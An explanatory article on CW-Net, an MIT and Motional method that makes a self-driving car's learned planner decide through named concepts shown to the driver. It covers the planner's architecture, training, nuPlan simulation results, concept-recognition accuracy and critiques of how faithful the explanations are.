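# CW-Net: the MIT and Motional system for explaining a self-driving car's decisions

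## How a self-driving car decides, and what the CW-Net study set out to explain

CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) is a method for showing people, in real time, why a self-driving car acts as it does. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Motional, a company that runs robotaxis, published it in the journal *Nature* on 2 September 2026. According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, a driver in a test car and larger groups online predicted the car's behaviour better with CW-Net's explanations. The car drove about as well in simulation with CW-Net as without it.

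CW-Net applies to the planner, the part of the car's software that chooses the path the car will follow next. It makes the planner base its choice on named concepts, which are driving situations, such as "close to cyclist", that people have labelled in the training data. A screen in the car shows how strongly each concept applies. How much a driver can learn from the screen depends on where the planner sits among the car's other systems.

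### Perception, planner and controller

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) divide their test car's software into three stages in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, the first public version of the study.

Perception is the first stage. It takes in raw signals from the car's sensors, which include cameras and lidar (a device that measures distance with laser light), and computes a "scene context", which is a symbolic description of the car, the other road users, the map and the route. This description resembles a list, in which one entry might amount to "van, eleven metres ahead, standing still".

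The planner uses that description to generate a set of candidate trajectories, which are possible paths with speeds attached. One candidate might take the car round the van at a steady speed, and another might stop it behind the van. The planner scores every candidate, passes on the one with the highest score, and starts again with a new description of the scene.

The controller receives the chosen trajectory and works the steering, accelerator and brakes so that the car follows it.

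MIT AeroAstro uses "planner" more broadly, to include the processing of camera and lidar data. Kenny and colleagues' narrower usage is better for understanding their results because it separates two faults that look alike from the driver's seat. Perception may miss an object, or it may detect and list the object correctly while the planner has no input through which that entry could affect the path. Kenny and colleagues encountered the second fault with a cyclist.

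The test car also had rule-based safety systems that could overrule the planner and force a stop. So a person who sees the car stop, even when stopping is sensible, cannot tell from the stop alone whether the planner chose it or the safety systems overrode a plan to keep driving.

### Why a planner that learned from people gives no readable reasons

The planner in the CW-Net study has no hand-written rules that an engineer could check to find out why the car braked. Motional trained it on expert human driving (80 hours, according to the 2024 preprint) with a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. Engineers give the program examples of what people did, rather than a definition of good driving, and the program works out a way of scoring that ranks the human choices highest. The score, or "reward", therefore measures how human-like a candidate trajectory is.

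The planner gives each candidate τᵢ, from τ₁ to τₖ, a reward rᵢ, and the car follows the candidate with the largest reward. The only difficult part is how the planner arrives at each reward.

The car's decision is made inside a deep neural network, a program that consists of many layers of arithmetic whose settings change slightly with each training example. Between the description of the scene and the final rewards, the network converts everything into strings of numbers. These numbers determine the decision, but engineers didn't assign them meanings, and training doesn't require them to correspond to anything people have a word for. An engineer who printed them all out might see a final reward of 0.83 for stopping and 0.79 for driving on, but couldn't tell whether the van, the kerb or the bend in the road made the difference. The original network is a "black-box" planner in the sense that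 engineers can inspect every number in it without learning why it made a choice.

A recording of a human driver slowing down does not include the driver's reason. Suppose that drivers in the recordings usually stop behind stationary vehicles, and that these scenes share other features. A network that learns from the recordings may come to favour stopping wherever those features appear, whether or not there is a vehicle in the road. Kenny and colleagues call such learned driving policies "implicit". The network reproduces people's habits but contains no statement of them, so it is hard to tell what caused a given decision or to predict the next one.

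### The driver who guesses wrong

Companies that test self-driving cars usually put a trained safety driver at the wheel to take over when needed. In Kenny and colleagues' tests, the safety driver drove by hand between trials, switched on self-driving mode at the start of each one, watched how the car performed and took back control if it drove unsafely. A support engineer and a researcher rode along. The engineer set the destinations and ran CW-Net, and the researcher directed the testing.

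A driver who waits until the car has plainly made a mistake may take over too late, so drivers need to predict what the car will do. They base their predictions on a mental model, a working idea of why the car acts as it does and how it will act next. People form such models quickly and from very little evidence.

Suppose a commuter's car can steer and brake itself on the motorway. One morning it brakes hard just before a bridge because its software has mistaken the bridge's shadow for an obstacle. A lorry in the next lane had drifted towards the line a moment earlier, so the commuter concludes that the car was avoiding the lorry and is impressed. The next day there is no lorry, so the commuter doesn't expect the car to brake, but it brakes at the same spot with another vehicle close behind.

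Engineers call this fault phantom braking, which means braking for an obstacle that is not there. The commuter's mistake, which is separate from the software's, was a wrong mental model. That model fitted everything the commuter had seen and did no harm on the first day, but it failed when the circumstances changed.

An explanation here means an answer to why the car did one thing and not another. The commuter's explanation was plausible but false. A machine can also produce plausible but false explanations, for instance when a separate program looks at the scene after the event and composes a likely reason. Kenny and colleagues wanted explanations that are "causally faithful", meaning made of the same quantities that determine the decision. A causally faithful explanation can still be wrong about the road. If the planner stops because it wrongly classifies the scene as one with a stopped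 vehicle ahead, then "approaching stopped vehicle" is the faithful explanation, even though the road is empty.

Before CW-Net, researchers had studied how to explain automated driving by using surveys and simulated scenes, having a human driver in the car play the part of the machine, or asking large language models to describe a driving decision after the fact. Kenny and colleagues objected that this work was theoretical, did not faithfully explain the car's own reasoning, or had been done only in simulation. They set out to put faithful explanations into a real car and see whether these explanations changed what the driver believed and then how the driver acted.

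That is a narrower aim than making cars safer. Kenny and colleagues measured understanding and prediction. They also argue that a driver who can anticipate the car's mistakes will drive more safely, and they cite accidents, some fatal, in which poor communication between car and driver played a part. Whether CW-Net reduces crashes "remains unestablished", according to The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

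### Publication history, authors and Motional

Kenny and colleagues first posted the study on 27 November 2024 as a preprint, a paper made public before a journal accepts it. They posted revised versions on 22 December 2025 and 14 June 2026, and *Nature* published the article on 2 September 2026 under its 2024 title.

The evidence about people changed most between the first version of the paper and the last. The November 2024 abstract bases its case on the real car and its driver and does not mention an online study, but the body includes one in which 120 participants rated how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken first idea of what the car was doing. The Rundown describes two online studies in the *Nature* version. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 nonexperts. The other analysed answers from 99 people to study situational awareness, roughly a person's grasp of what is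 happening around the car and what will happen next. It compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. Asking people to predict what the car will do is a harder test than asking whether they agree with a mistaken belief, so the later studies bear more directly on the main claim. Because the studies changed, figures from the 2024 preprint may not match the journal's.

The accounts differ a little on where the car drove. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, describes a car with CW-Net collecting data on a private test track and on public roads around Las Vegas. The Rundown reports that a person drove the car manually during the public-road recordings for the situational-awareness study, and all the road tests in the 2024 preprint took place on a closed course or a private lot. These details suggest that CW-Net did not steer a car through city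 traffic.

The study has nine authors. Eoin Kenny, the lead author, was a postdoctoral researcher at MIT and now works on AI at J.P. Morgan Chase. The two senior authors are Julie Shah, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT who directs its Interactive Robotics Group, and Momchil Tomov, a research scientist at Motional who also listed a Harvard affiliation in 2024. The others are Laura Major, Motional's president and chief executive, and five of the company's researchers and engineers: Yunqing Hu, Tung Phan-Minh, Akshay Dharmavaram, Shreyas Rajesh and Sang Uk Lee. Shah and Major had earlier written a book about people working alongside robots, *What to Expect When You're Expecting Robots* (2020).

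Seven of the nine authors worked at Motional. Three of them (Phan-Minh, Tomov and Lee) had also co-written the earlier paper on the training method behind the planner, so the study is partly engineers explaining their own system. The authors declare no competing interests in the 2024 preprint, though they list their Motional affiliations on its first page. A company that sells rides in self-driving cars stands to gain from evidence that people can understand such cars, which is a reason to want an independent replication. However, the road cases show the company's own planner going wrong, which makes the study less obviously promotional.

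Motional, majority-owned by Hyundai Motor Group, began carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas with nobody at the wheel on 2 December 2026 (Broderick, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, 2026). The same Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars had joined the Uber app in March with a human operator in the driver's seat (Modern Robotics, *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas*, 2026). Two years earlier, Motional had halted its commercial operations and cut roughly 40% of its staff after its co-founder Aptiv withdrew funding (The Next Web, *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas*, 2026).

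The CW-Net results do not describe the cars in that service, because the study used what Tomov calls "an earlier experimental version" of Motional's learned planner. Tomov writes that this version performed competitively but had "notable gaps", which were part of its appeal because they gave CW-Net something to explain. Indian Autos Blog's *Motional Targets Fully Driverless Robotaxi Launch in Las Vegas* (2026) reported in January that Motional was moving towards a single learned system that merges perception, decision-making and control. CW-Net plugs into a separate planner, so it might need some adapting to fit such a system.

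### The tests

Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net in three settings:

- Simulation, on a large public collection of driving data called nuPlan, to check whether the car still drove well and whether CW-Net recognised the concepts correctly.
- Three road cases with a real car and a safety driver: a car that stopped beside parked vehicles, a car that braked at a traffic cone, and a car that stopped for a cyclist.
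- Online studies, in which people who had not been in the car judged or predicted its behaviour with and without the concept explanations.

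## How CW-Net makes a car decide through named concepts

CW-Net changes a version of DriveIRL, a planner that Motional had already used to drive through heavy traffic in Las Vegas. Kenny and colleagues rebuilt only the planner's last step, which assigns a reward to each candidate trajectory.

### DriveIRL and what it learned from people

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes how DriveIRL generates, checks and scores candidate paths for the car. Rules written by engineers generate the candidates, usually 50 to 150, which follow the route with anything from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A rule-based safety filter then discards any candidate that could lead to a collision. A candidate passes only if the car could follow it for one second and then brake firmly without coming within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead,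 even if that vehicle brakes hard. A neural network scores the candidates that pass.

Motional used machine learning only for the scoring because the other two jobs are fairly easy to write rules for. It is much easier for an engineer to specify how tightly a car can turn than how early a good driver begins to slow for a queue. Engineers who tune driving preferences by hand often improve the car's behavior in one situation and make it worse in another.

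The most direct way to learn from a driver is to train a network to copy their steering and braking. Small errors then grow, because they move the car into positions the recorded driver was never in, where the network has no example to copy. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a way of scoring paths instead of copying actions, but *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) notes that training can be unstable and computationally demanding, that it needs a lot of data, and that the result is hard to interpret.

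In DriveIRL, the inference takes the form of a multiple-choice problem. *TreeIRL* (2025), a paper on a later planner, calls this "a classification problem", because the network only has to pick the best candidate from a list. The network's rewards are converted into probabilities with this formula:

P(τ\*) = exp r(τ\*) / Σ exp r(τ)

Here τ\* is the candidate closest to what the human driver did, r is the reward, and the sum runs over all the candidates. Suppose there are only two candidates, stopping and driving on, with rewards of 2 and 1. The formula gives stopping a probability of 0.73 and driving on 0.27. If the human stopped, the network was roughly right and training changes it a little. If the human drove on, training changes it more, to raise the reward for driving on in similar scenes.

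Phan-Minh and colleagues assembled about 556 hours of driving in 182,032 short scenes and used three-fifths of them for training. The planner in the CW-Net study had only 80 hours of driving, which may be one reason for the gaps Tomov mentions. On the Las Vegas Strip, the 2022 planner drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles with its safety filter on, and the driver took over only where the test rules required it. With the filter off, it drove 8.8 of 11 miles, and the driver stepped in twice because of how the car behaved.

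The 2022 network was partly transparent, because an engineer could look separately at the six weighted scores it added up. Each score covered one measure that engineers had designed, such as the time to a possible collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead or the sharpest change in acceleration. However, the measures influenced one another before the network scored them, so a low "speed limit" score could reflect other measures too. A figure about changes in acceleration is also of little use to a driver with only a second or two to react.

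### The original planner, step by step

The version of the planner in the CW-Net study has four parts, which Kenny and colleagues label with letters. It reaches a decision in five steps:

1. The scene encoder, H, turns the description of the scene into a string of numbers, h.
2. The trajectory generator, G, produces the candidates. In the 2024 preprint, rules make 143 of them and the network supplies three more, for a total of 146.
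3. The joint encoder, E, combines h with one candidate, τᵢ. Its output is another string of numbers, which represents that path in that scene.
4. The reward layer, R, turns this string into a single number, the reward rᵢ.
5. The planner repeats steps 3 and 4 for every candidate and picks the one with the highest reward.

In one line:

rᵢ = R(E(h, τᵢ))

All 146 candidate paths share the same scene, so any difference between their rewards comes from how E represents each path in that scene. E's output is therefore the natural place to look for an explanation of the planner's choice, but the planner is a black box because that output is a set of unlabelled numbers.

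### Replacing the reward layer

Kenny and colleagues removed R and put two new parts in its place. The first is a concept classifier, C, which turns E's output into a short list of concept scores. The second is a new reward layer, R′, which computes the reward from those scores:

r′ᵢ = R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

The car follows the candidate with the highest r′. R′ has no other input, so anything about the scene that affects the ranking has to pass through the concept scores. An older family of networks, concept bottleneck models, works on the same principle. (In a second, "parallel" version of CW-Net, the original planner drives and the screen only displays the concepts.)

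H, G and E stay frozen, so training doesn't change their settings. This saves work, but it also affects what the concept scores can show, because C receives only what E passes on. If the planner's encoders discard a fact about the scene, C cannot recover it, and a concept that depends on that fact will tend to score low even when the object is in plain view. Kenny and colleagues could have given C its own access to the perception system's list of objects. C might then have recognised more, but a high score would no longer have shown that the planner had the information.

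Because G is frozen, CW-Net can explain only why one of the 146 candidate paths outranked the others, not why those paths were the candidates. If none of them is good, the concept scores explain only the choice of the least bad one.

### The concepts

Kenny and colleagues used two sets of concepts, one with eight and one with ten. The eight have the same names as tags that Phan-Minh and colleagues had used in 2022 to sort their driving scenes. The 2022 definitions show how precise, and sometimes how arbitrary, such labels are:

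| Concept | Definition of the 2022 tag |
|---|---|
| Straight | The car drives straight throughout, and its heading changes by less than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) |
| Right | The car turns right by more than 60 degrees |
| Left | The car turns left by more than 60 degrees |
| Stopped | The car does not move during the scene |
| Slow | The car drives slower than 2.64 metres per second (about 9.5 km/h) |
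| Intersection | The car passes through an intersection, whatever the traffic lights show |
| Close | The car is less than 1.7 seconds behind the vehicle ahead |
| Approaching stopped vehicle (ASV) | The car moves towards a stopped vehicle ahead and gets within 10 metres of it |

CW-Net defines at least one of these differently. Its "close" means within 3 metres, whereas the 2022 definition uses a gap in time. At 36 km/h, a car 10 metres behind another is one second behind it, which counts as close under the 2022 definition but not under CW-Net's. A driver who sees "close" at 5% in that position could reasonably think the planner has missed the car in front.

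The ten-concept set is the one that includes "close to cyclist", since none of the eight concerns cyclists.

The concepts differ in how much they can explain. Five of the eight (straight, right, left, stopped and slow) describe the car's own motion, and "stopped" does little to explain why the car stopped. A driver who wants a reason must rely mostly on the other three: "intersection", which describes the place, and "close" and "approaching stopped vehicle", which concern another road user. The motion concepts still help the planner distinguish between candidate paths. For example, a path that stops should get a very different score for "stopped" than one that continues through the same scene.

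### An invented example

The following numbers and formula are invented, and are much simpler than anything in the real planner. Suppose that the reward depends on two concepts, ASV and STOPPED:

r′ = 2 × ASV × STOPPED + (1 − STOPPED)

The first term rewards stopping when there seems to be a stopped vehicle ahead. The second rewards continuing. Of the two candidates, one stops the car and has a STOPPED score of 0.9, and the other continues and has a STOPPED score of 0.1. For simplicity, both have the same ASV score.

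If ASV is 0.8, the stopping path earns 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.54 and the continuing path earns 2 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.06. If ASV is 0.2, the order reverses:

| ASV score | Reward for stopping | Reward for continuing | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.54 | 1.06 | Stops |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.94 | Continues |

Nothing else changed between the two rows, so the ASV score is a causally faithful explanation of the different decision.

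The two rewards are equal when ASV is 0.5, so someone who knew the formula could predict that the car would stop at 51% and continue at 49%. A driver sees the percentage but not the formula, and has to learn from experience roughly how high a score must be before the car acts on it. The real reward layer combines eight or ten scores, so there may be no single threshold to learn.

### Training the new parts

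Kenny and colleagues trained C and R′ with two losses. A loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is, and training adjusts the network to reduce that number.

The first loss compares the concept scores with the labels. If a training example is labeled "approaching stopped vehicle", the loss is large when C gives that concept a score of 0.3 and small when the score is 0.95. Without this loss, C could output any numbers useful for driving, and nothing would tie them to the concept names on the screen.

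The second loss compares CW-Net's choice with the original planner's. If the original planner ranks a gentle stop first, CW-Net incurs a penalty for ranking something else above it. This loss trains CW-Net to match the original planner rather than a human driver, because the purpose was to explain an existing planner, including its mistakes. So if the original planner tends to brake for no good reason, CW-Net should learn to do the same.

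The two losses can conflict. Suppose the original planner slows down in narrow lanes, and there is no concept for a narrow lane. R′ receives only concept scores, so it has no direct way to copy this behavior. CW-Net may then fail to slow down, or training may shift an existing score, so that "slow" comes out at 0.64 instead of 0.60 whenever the lane is narrow. This shift barely increases the first loss, and R′ can use it to reproduce the original choice. The screen would still show a plausible percentage for "slow", but that number would also reflect whether the lane is narrow, which the concept's name does not indicate.

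### How large the training set was

MIT AeroAstro puts the training set at 130 million examples of scenes, each with several labelled concepts. The 2024 preprint gives much smaller numbers of scenes: 500,000 in one training set and 3 million in another. It then multiplies each by 141 trajectories, which makes 70.5 million and 423 million scene-trajectory pairs. (Why 141, when the planner generates 146 candidates, is unclear.)

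MIT's figure of 130 million may also count pairs. CW-Net computes its concept scores for one path in one scene, so a pair is the natural unit of training. Dividing 130 million by 141 gives about 922,000 scenes, which is between the two numbers in the preprint. The figure therefore more likely counts pairs, but neither MIT AeroAstro nor Tomov confirms this, and the phrase "examples of scenes" suggests that it counts scenes.

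MIT AeroAstro credits the size of the data for CW-Net's ability to identify concepts in a wide range of settings. For that purpose, the number of different scenes matters far more than the number of paths through them, because 141 paths through one junction cover only one arrangement of traffic.

### Whether the highest scores drive the decision

The concept scores together determine the reward, so the highest score is not necessarily the reason for the car's decision. A driver who sees "approaching stopped vehicle" at 80% and everything else near zero will assume that the car is braking because of the stopped vehicle. But the low scores are also inputs to R′, and small differences among them might matter as much as the one high score.

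Rountree, Verma and colleagues measured this in two simulated tasks in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026). Julie Shah, a senior author of the CW-Net study, also co-wrote this paper. The researchers trained networks with CW-Net's architecture to fly one aircraft behind another and to drive in CarRacing, a simple game in which a car follows a track. The aircraft task had four concepts (lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive), two of which apply at any moment. CarRacing had three (straight, left and right), of which exactly one applies at any moment.

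To find out which scores mattered, Rountree and colleagues paired similar moments whose labels differed in one respect, such as climbing in one and diving in the other. They replaced one moment's concept scores with the other's, one group at a time, and recorded how much each replacement changed the output. If the concepts work as their names suggest, nearly all of the change should come from the concepts that apply to those moments.

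In CW-Net, the concepts that applied accounted for only 50.0% of the effect in the aircraft task, where two of the four concepts applied, and 33.1% in CarRacing, where one of the three did. These shares are about what an even spread over all the concepts would produce. Poor recognition was not the cause, since CW-Net identified the type of pursuit correctly 91.2% of the time, climbing or diving 98.2% of the time, and the CarRacing concepts 90.0% of the time.

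Another result from CarRacing may help explain this. CW-Net reproduced the expert's control commands with a mean squared error of 0.0015, far below the 0.0419 of the alternative that Rountree and colleagues propose. The labels left, right and straight cannot specify exactly how far to turn the wheel or press the brake, so CW-Net may have achieved this precision because its scores carried extra detail, as in the narrow-lane example.

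Their alternative, CCW-Net (Causal Concept Wrapper Network), represents each concept as a string of numbers and pushes the whole string towards zero when the concept is absent, so that it has little effect. Extra losses during training penalise any effect that remains. With these changes, the concepts that applied accounted for 94.5% of the effect in the aircraft task and 89.8% in CarRacing. This share depended on the quality of the labels. When Rountree and colleagues made 10% of the aircraft labels wrong, it fell from 97.3% to 71.6% in one set of trials, while recognition accuracy barely changed.

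These experiments did not use Motional's planner, which ranks candidate trajectories and has more concepts, so the percentages may not carry over to the test car. They do show that "causally faithful" has a narrower meaning than a driver might suppose. A driver can safely conclude that the planner's decision depended only on the concept scores, but it is less safe to assume that the concept with the largest percentage on the screen was the main reason, unless someone also changes the scene and watches what the car does.

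### From stored examples to general concepts

CW-Net's predecessor, PW-Net (Prototype-Wrapper Network), explained decisions by comparing situations with stored examples. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) describes it as a wrapper for any trained network that chooses actions. A person selects a few typical situations, called prototypes, and the network must base its actions on how closely the present situation resembles them. In a driving game, the prototypes stand for a right turn, a left turn, accelerating and braking, according to the code's instructions as copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms.

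Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, set out the calculation. The frozen encoder of the original network turns the present situation into a string of numbers, z. For each action i and prototype j, a small trainable layer converts z into a version zᵢⱼ that the network can compare with the prototype pᵢⱼ. The similarity is

sim = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

where d is the distance between zᵢⱼ and pᵢⱼ, and ε is a very small number that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores about 9.2, a distance of 1 scores about 0.7, and a distance of 10 scores about 0.01. So only close matches count for much. The strength of each action is a weighted sum of the similarities:

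a′ᵢ = Σⱼ W′ᵢⱼ × sim(zᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)

People set the weights W′ by hand, and training adjusts only the small layers so that the result copies the original network. Like CW-Net, this method keeps the original encoder frozen, passes its output through something people can name, and is trained to imitate the network it explains.

Kenny, Tucker and Shah found that PW-Net performed no worse than the original networks, and that people in a user study were better at judging when to trust it. When Borzillo and colleagues ran their own comparison, PW-Net matched the original in the driving game (an average score of 218.57 against 218.41) and did slightly worse in Pong (10.72 against 11.94).

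The prototypes were the weak point. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that hand-picked examples are hard to acquire and scale, and inconsistent from one setting to another. A driving game might need only a handful, but city traffic would need stored examples of stopped vans, stopped buses, stopped cars at night and so on, and somebody would have to decide when the collection was complete. The network can learn its own prototypes instead, but this can easily go wrong. Borzillo and colleagues tried a variant in which the network learned both the prototypes and the weights, and a single layer replaced the separate small ones. The score in the driving game fell to about 112. Their more elaborate method, Shared-PW-Net, brought it back up to 219.35.

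General concepts avoid this problem. "Approaching stopped vehicle" covers vans, buses and cars, and a rule such as "within 10 metres of a stopped vehicle ahead" can label millions of recorded scenes without anyone choosing examples. A driver can also read a concept's name and percentage at a glance, whereas comparing the road with a stored scene takes time and attention.

Moving from prototypes to concept scores had drawbacks. A prototype is a particular situation that a person can look at, while a concept score is a single number. Rountree and colleagues point out that this number can express whether a concept is present, or how strongly, but not what form it takes. For example, a score of 80% for "approaching stopped vehicle" looks the same whether the planner is responding to a van in the lane or a car parked beside the lane.

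CW-Net also drops PW-Net's hand-set weights. In PW-Net, a person set how much resemblance to a left turn counted towards steering left, so an engineer could look up the number. CW-Net instead learns during training how to combine the concept scores into a reward. The driver can see which concepts the planner recognised, but has to watch the car to work out how the planner uses them.

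## Simulation tests of driving quality and concept recognition

A planner that must base every choice on eight or ten concept scores could easily drive worse than one that can use all its internal numbers. Kenny and colleagues tested for this in simulation, and separately tested whether the concept classifier recognised the situations it was trained to identify. According to the 2024 preprint, CW-Net drove almost exactly as well as the original planner but recognised most of its concepts poorly.

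### nuPlan and closed-loop simulation

The driving test used nuPlan, a public benchmark that Motional built from recordings of people driving. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, which software sorted into 73 types of scenario. A simulator recreates a short stretch of a recording, replaces the human driver with a planner and scores the result.

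The simulator can do this in two ways. In open-loop simulation, the planner proposes a path at each moment, but the simulated car follows the recorded human's path, so a planner that steers slightly too far left never has to recover from that error. In closed-loop simulation, the car follows the planner's path, so each choice affects the next scene. If the planner brakes late, the car is closer to the van ahead when the planner makes its next decision, and small errors can build up as they would on a road.

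Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite orders. Karnchanachari and colleagues report that UrbanDriver, a planner trained to imitate people, scored 0.90 out of 1 in open loop and 0.68 in closed loop. A simple rule-based planner, which follows the middle of the lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, scored 0.30 in open loop and 0.73 in closed loop. Kenny and colleagues used closed-loop simulation, which is the harder test for a learned planner.

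The researchers do not state how the surrounding traffic behaved. nuPlan can replay other road users' recorded movements exactly, even if they then hit the simulated car. It can also let other vehicles react, although pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording. The choice matters most when the simulated car sets off later than the human driver did, because replayed traffic moves as if the car had left on time.

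The planner also gets an unusually clean description of the scene. The software that labelled the recordings could use data from later moments as well as earlier ones, which a car on the road cannot do, and the recordings exclude heavy rain and night driving. When Karnchanachari and colleagues added realistic errors to the positions and sizes of objects, UrbanDriver's score with reacting traffic fell from 0.67 to 0.64. The simulations therefore test the planner's decisions but reveal little about how it would handle perception errors.

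### Driving with and without CW-Net

Kenny and colleagues report results for three scenario types. The distance from the human path is the gap, in metres, between the simulated car and where the human driver was at the same moment. Progress is how far the car travelled along the route, as a share of the human's distance. A collision is "at fault" in nuPlan if the car hits something stopped or in front of it, or hits a neighbouring vehicle while changing lanes. A collision doesn't count if another vehicle hits the car from behind.

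In each cell below, CW-Net's figure comes first and the original planner's second.

| Scenario type | Scenarios | Distance from human path at 5 seconds | Progress | Free of at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 968 | 0.780 m / 0.778 m | 94.0% / 93.9% | 90.9% / 90.9% |
| Slowing from high speed | 1,099 | 0.930 m / 0.930 m | 99.0% / 99.0% | 94.5% / 94.3% |
| Starting from rest | 919 | 1.244 m / 1.250 m | 74.1% / 73.6% | 80.7% / 80.3% |

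Starting from rest was the weak point for both planners. In these runs, they set off about 3.5 seconds late on average, covered about three-quarters of the human driver's distance, and had an at-fault collision nearly one time in five. CW-Net was unlikely to fix this weakness because it copies the original planner's choices.

Distance from the human path is a limited measure of good driving. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021), which first proposed the benchmark, gives the example of a car that could merge now or a little later. Both choices may be equally good, but the measure penalises whichever one the recorded driver did not make. Two planners can also get the same score while driving differently, for example if one car is a metre ahead of the human and the other a metre behind. The similar progress and collision rates, and CW-Net's 94 to 95% agreement with the original planner's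 choices on held-out data, make it more likely that the two planners drove alike.

### The claim of a difference below 1%

Kenny and colleagues report a "less than 1% difference across all metrics", which is true of 19 of the 21 pairs of figures in their full results. The two exceptions are both distances from the human path in the starting-from-rest scenarios. The average distance was 8.92 metres for CW-Net and 9.02 for the original planner, a difference of 1.1%. At ten seconds the distances were 4.61 and 4.67 metres, a difference of 1.3%. Both exceptions favour CW-Net, so they don't weaken the conclusion. The largest difference favouring the original planner was 0.9%, in the timing of deceleration.

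CW-Net's small advantages over the original planner are not evidence that it drives better. In the starting-from-rest scenarios, its collision-free rate corresponds to 742 runs without a collision, compared with 738 for the original planner. Even if only those four runs had different outcomes, chance could easily explain the difference, since four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight.

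Tomov describes the result more generously, as a difference of less than 1% from "top autonomous driving algorithms". In the preprint, that figure compares CW-Net with the planner it was built from. Kenny and colleagues separately make the looser claim that the original planner was competitive with the best entries in a public nuPlan contest, except when starting from rest. Karnchanachari and colleagues report that the top four entries scored 0.93 to 0.99 for avoiding at-fault collisions in closed loop, while CW-Net's rates were 0.81 to 0.95. The contest used different scenario types, so the comparison is rough. The *Nature* version may contain a broader benchmark that Tomov had in mind.

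The choice of scenarios leaves a larger gap in the evidence. Kenny and colleagues ran CW-Net on nuPlan's whole validation set, but their detailed results cover only three scenario types, none of which specifically tests turns or encounters with pedestrians. Those situations were among the hardest for the planners that Karnchanachari and colleagues tested. When the simulated traffic reacted to the car, UrbanDriver scored 0.98 behind a long vehicle, 0.24 when waiting for a pedestrian to cross and 0.12 at the start of a right turn. If ten concepts are too few to describe a scene, any loss in driving quality is more likely to show at a busy crossing than on a straight road.

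### How well CW-Net recognised its concepts

To test recognition, Kenny and colleagues held back 5% of the training data and compared the classifier's answers with the labels. They report four measures:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged scenes that really show the concept.
- **Recall** is the share of scenes showing the concept that the classifier flags.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high.
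- **Accuracy** normally means the share of all answers, yes or no, that are right.

Mean precision was 23%, recall 77%, F1 0.31 and accuracy 54%. The classifier caught most real cases but raised many false alarms.

The classifier for "close to another vehicle" had a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.10. It flagged 81% of the scenes in which another vehicle was within 3 metres, but only about one in ten of its flags was correct.

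How informative such a flag is depends on how common the situation is. If 2% of all scenes had a vehicle that close, a flagged scene would be five times as likely as the average scene to have one. If 10% did, the flag would add no information. Kenny and colleagues do not give these base rates.

For all 13 results that include precision and recall, the reported accuracy is halfway between the two, to within rounding. For "close to another vehicle", the halfway point is 0.455 and the reported accuracy is 0.45. Ordinary accuracy would not normally follow this pattern, so these figures are probably averages of precision and recall mislabeled as accuracy. If so, the reported accuracy of 54% does not mean that the classifier was right 54% of the time, and its true accuracy is unknown.

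| Concept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Fast | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Intersection (eight-concept set) | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Pick-up and drop-off zone | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Intersection (ten-concept set) | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Stopped | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Traffic light | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
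| Close to another vehicle | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Close to pedestrian | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Stop sign | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| Following another vehicle | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Close to cyclist | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

The classifier did best on "slow" and "fast", which describe the car's own speed. This is unsurprising, because it works from numbers that already encode the candidate path. The five concepts that involve other road users are the most useful to a driver, but all have an F1 of 0.33 or less. "Close to cyclist" came last, with fewer than one in 200 of its flags correct. In the road test with a cyclist, its score stayed below 1%.

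These measures may understate the display's usefulness, since a driver sees a changing percentage rather than a yes-or-no flag. A score that is always too high can still help if it rises when a vehicle comes near. The preprint includes no measure of how well the scores rank scenes, which would be needed to check this.

For most concepts, the 2024 figures contradict MIT News's statement that CW-Net can identify concepts "accurately in a wide range of settings". MIT News was announcing the *Nature* article, whose figures may be better, although The Rundown reports that the validation results in the article's supplement also show classification errors.

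### Whether the planner or the classifier is at fault

Kenny and colleagues expect better-trained planners to separate far more concepts on their own, so that companies' main systems will rarely have poor recognition, but the preprint doesn't test this on such a system. They also argue that poor recognition is informative. If a planner hasn't learned to distinguish red traffic lights from green ones, the concept scores will show the confusion and why the car might fail to stop.

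The second reply holds when the planner itself lacks the information, because the classifier receives only the frozen encoders' output. A low score then correctly reveals a gap in the planner's information, as it did for cyclists, for whom the planner had no suitable inputs.

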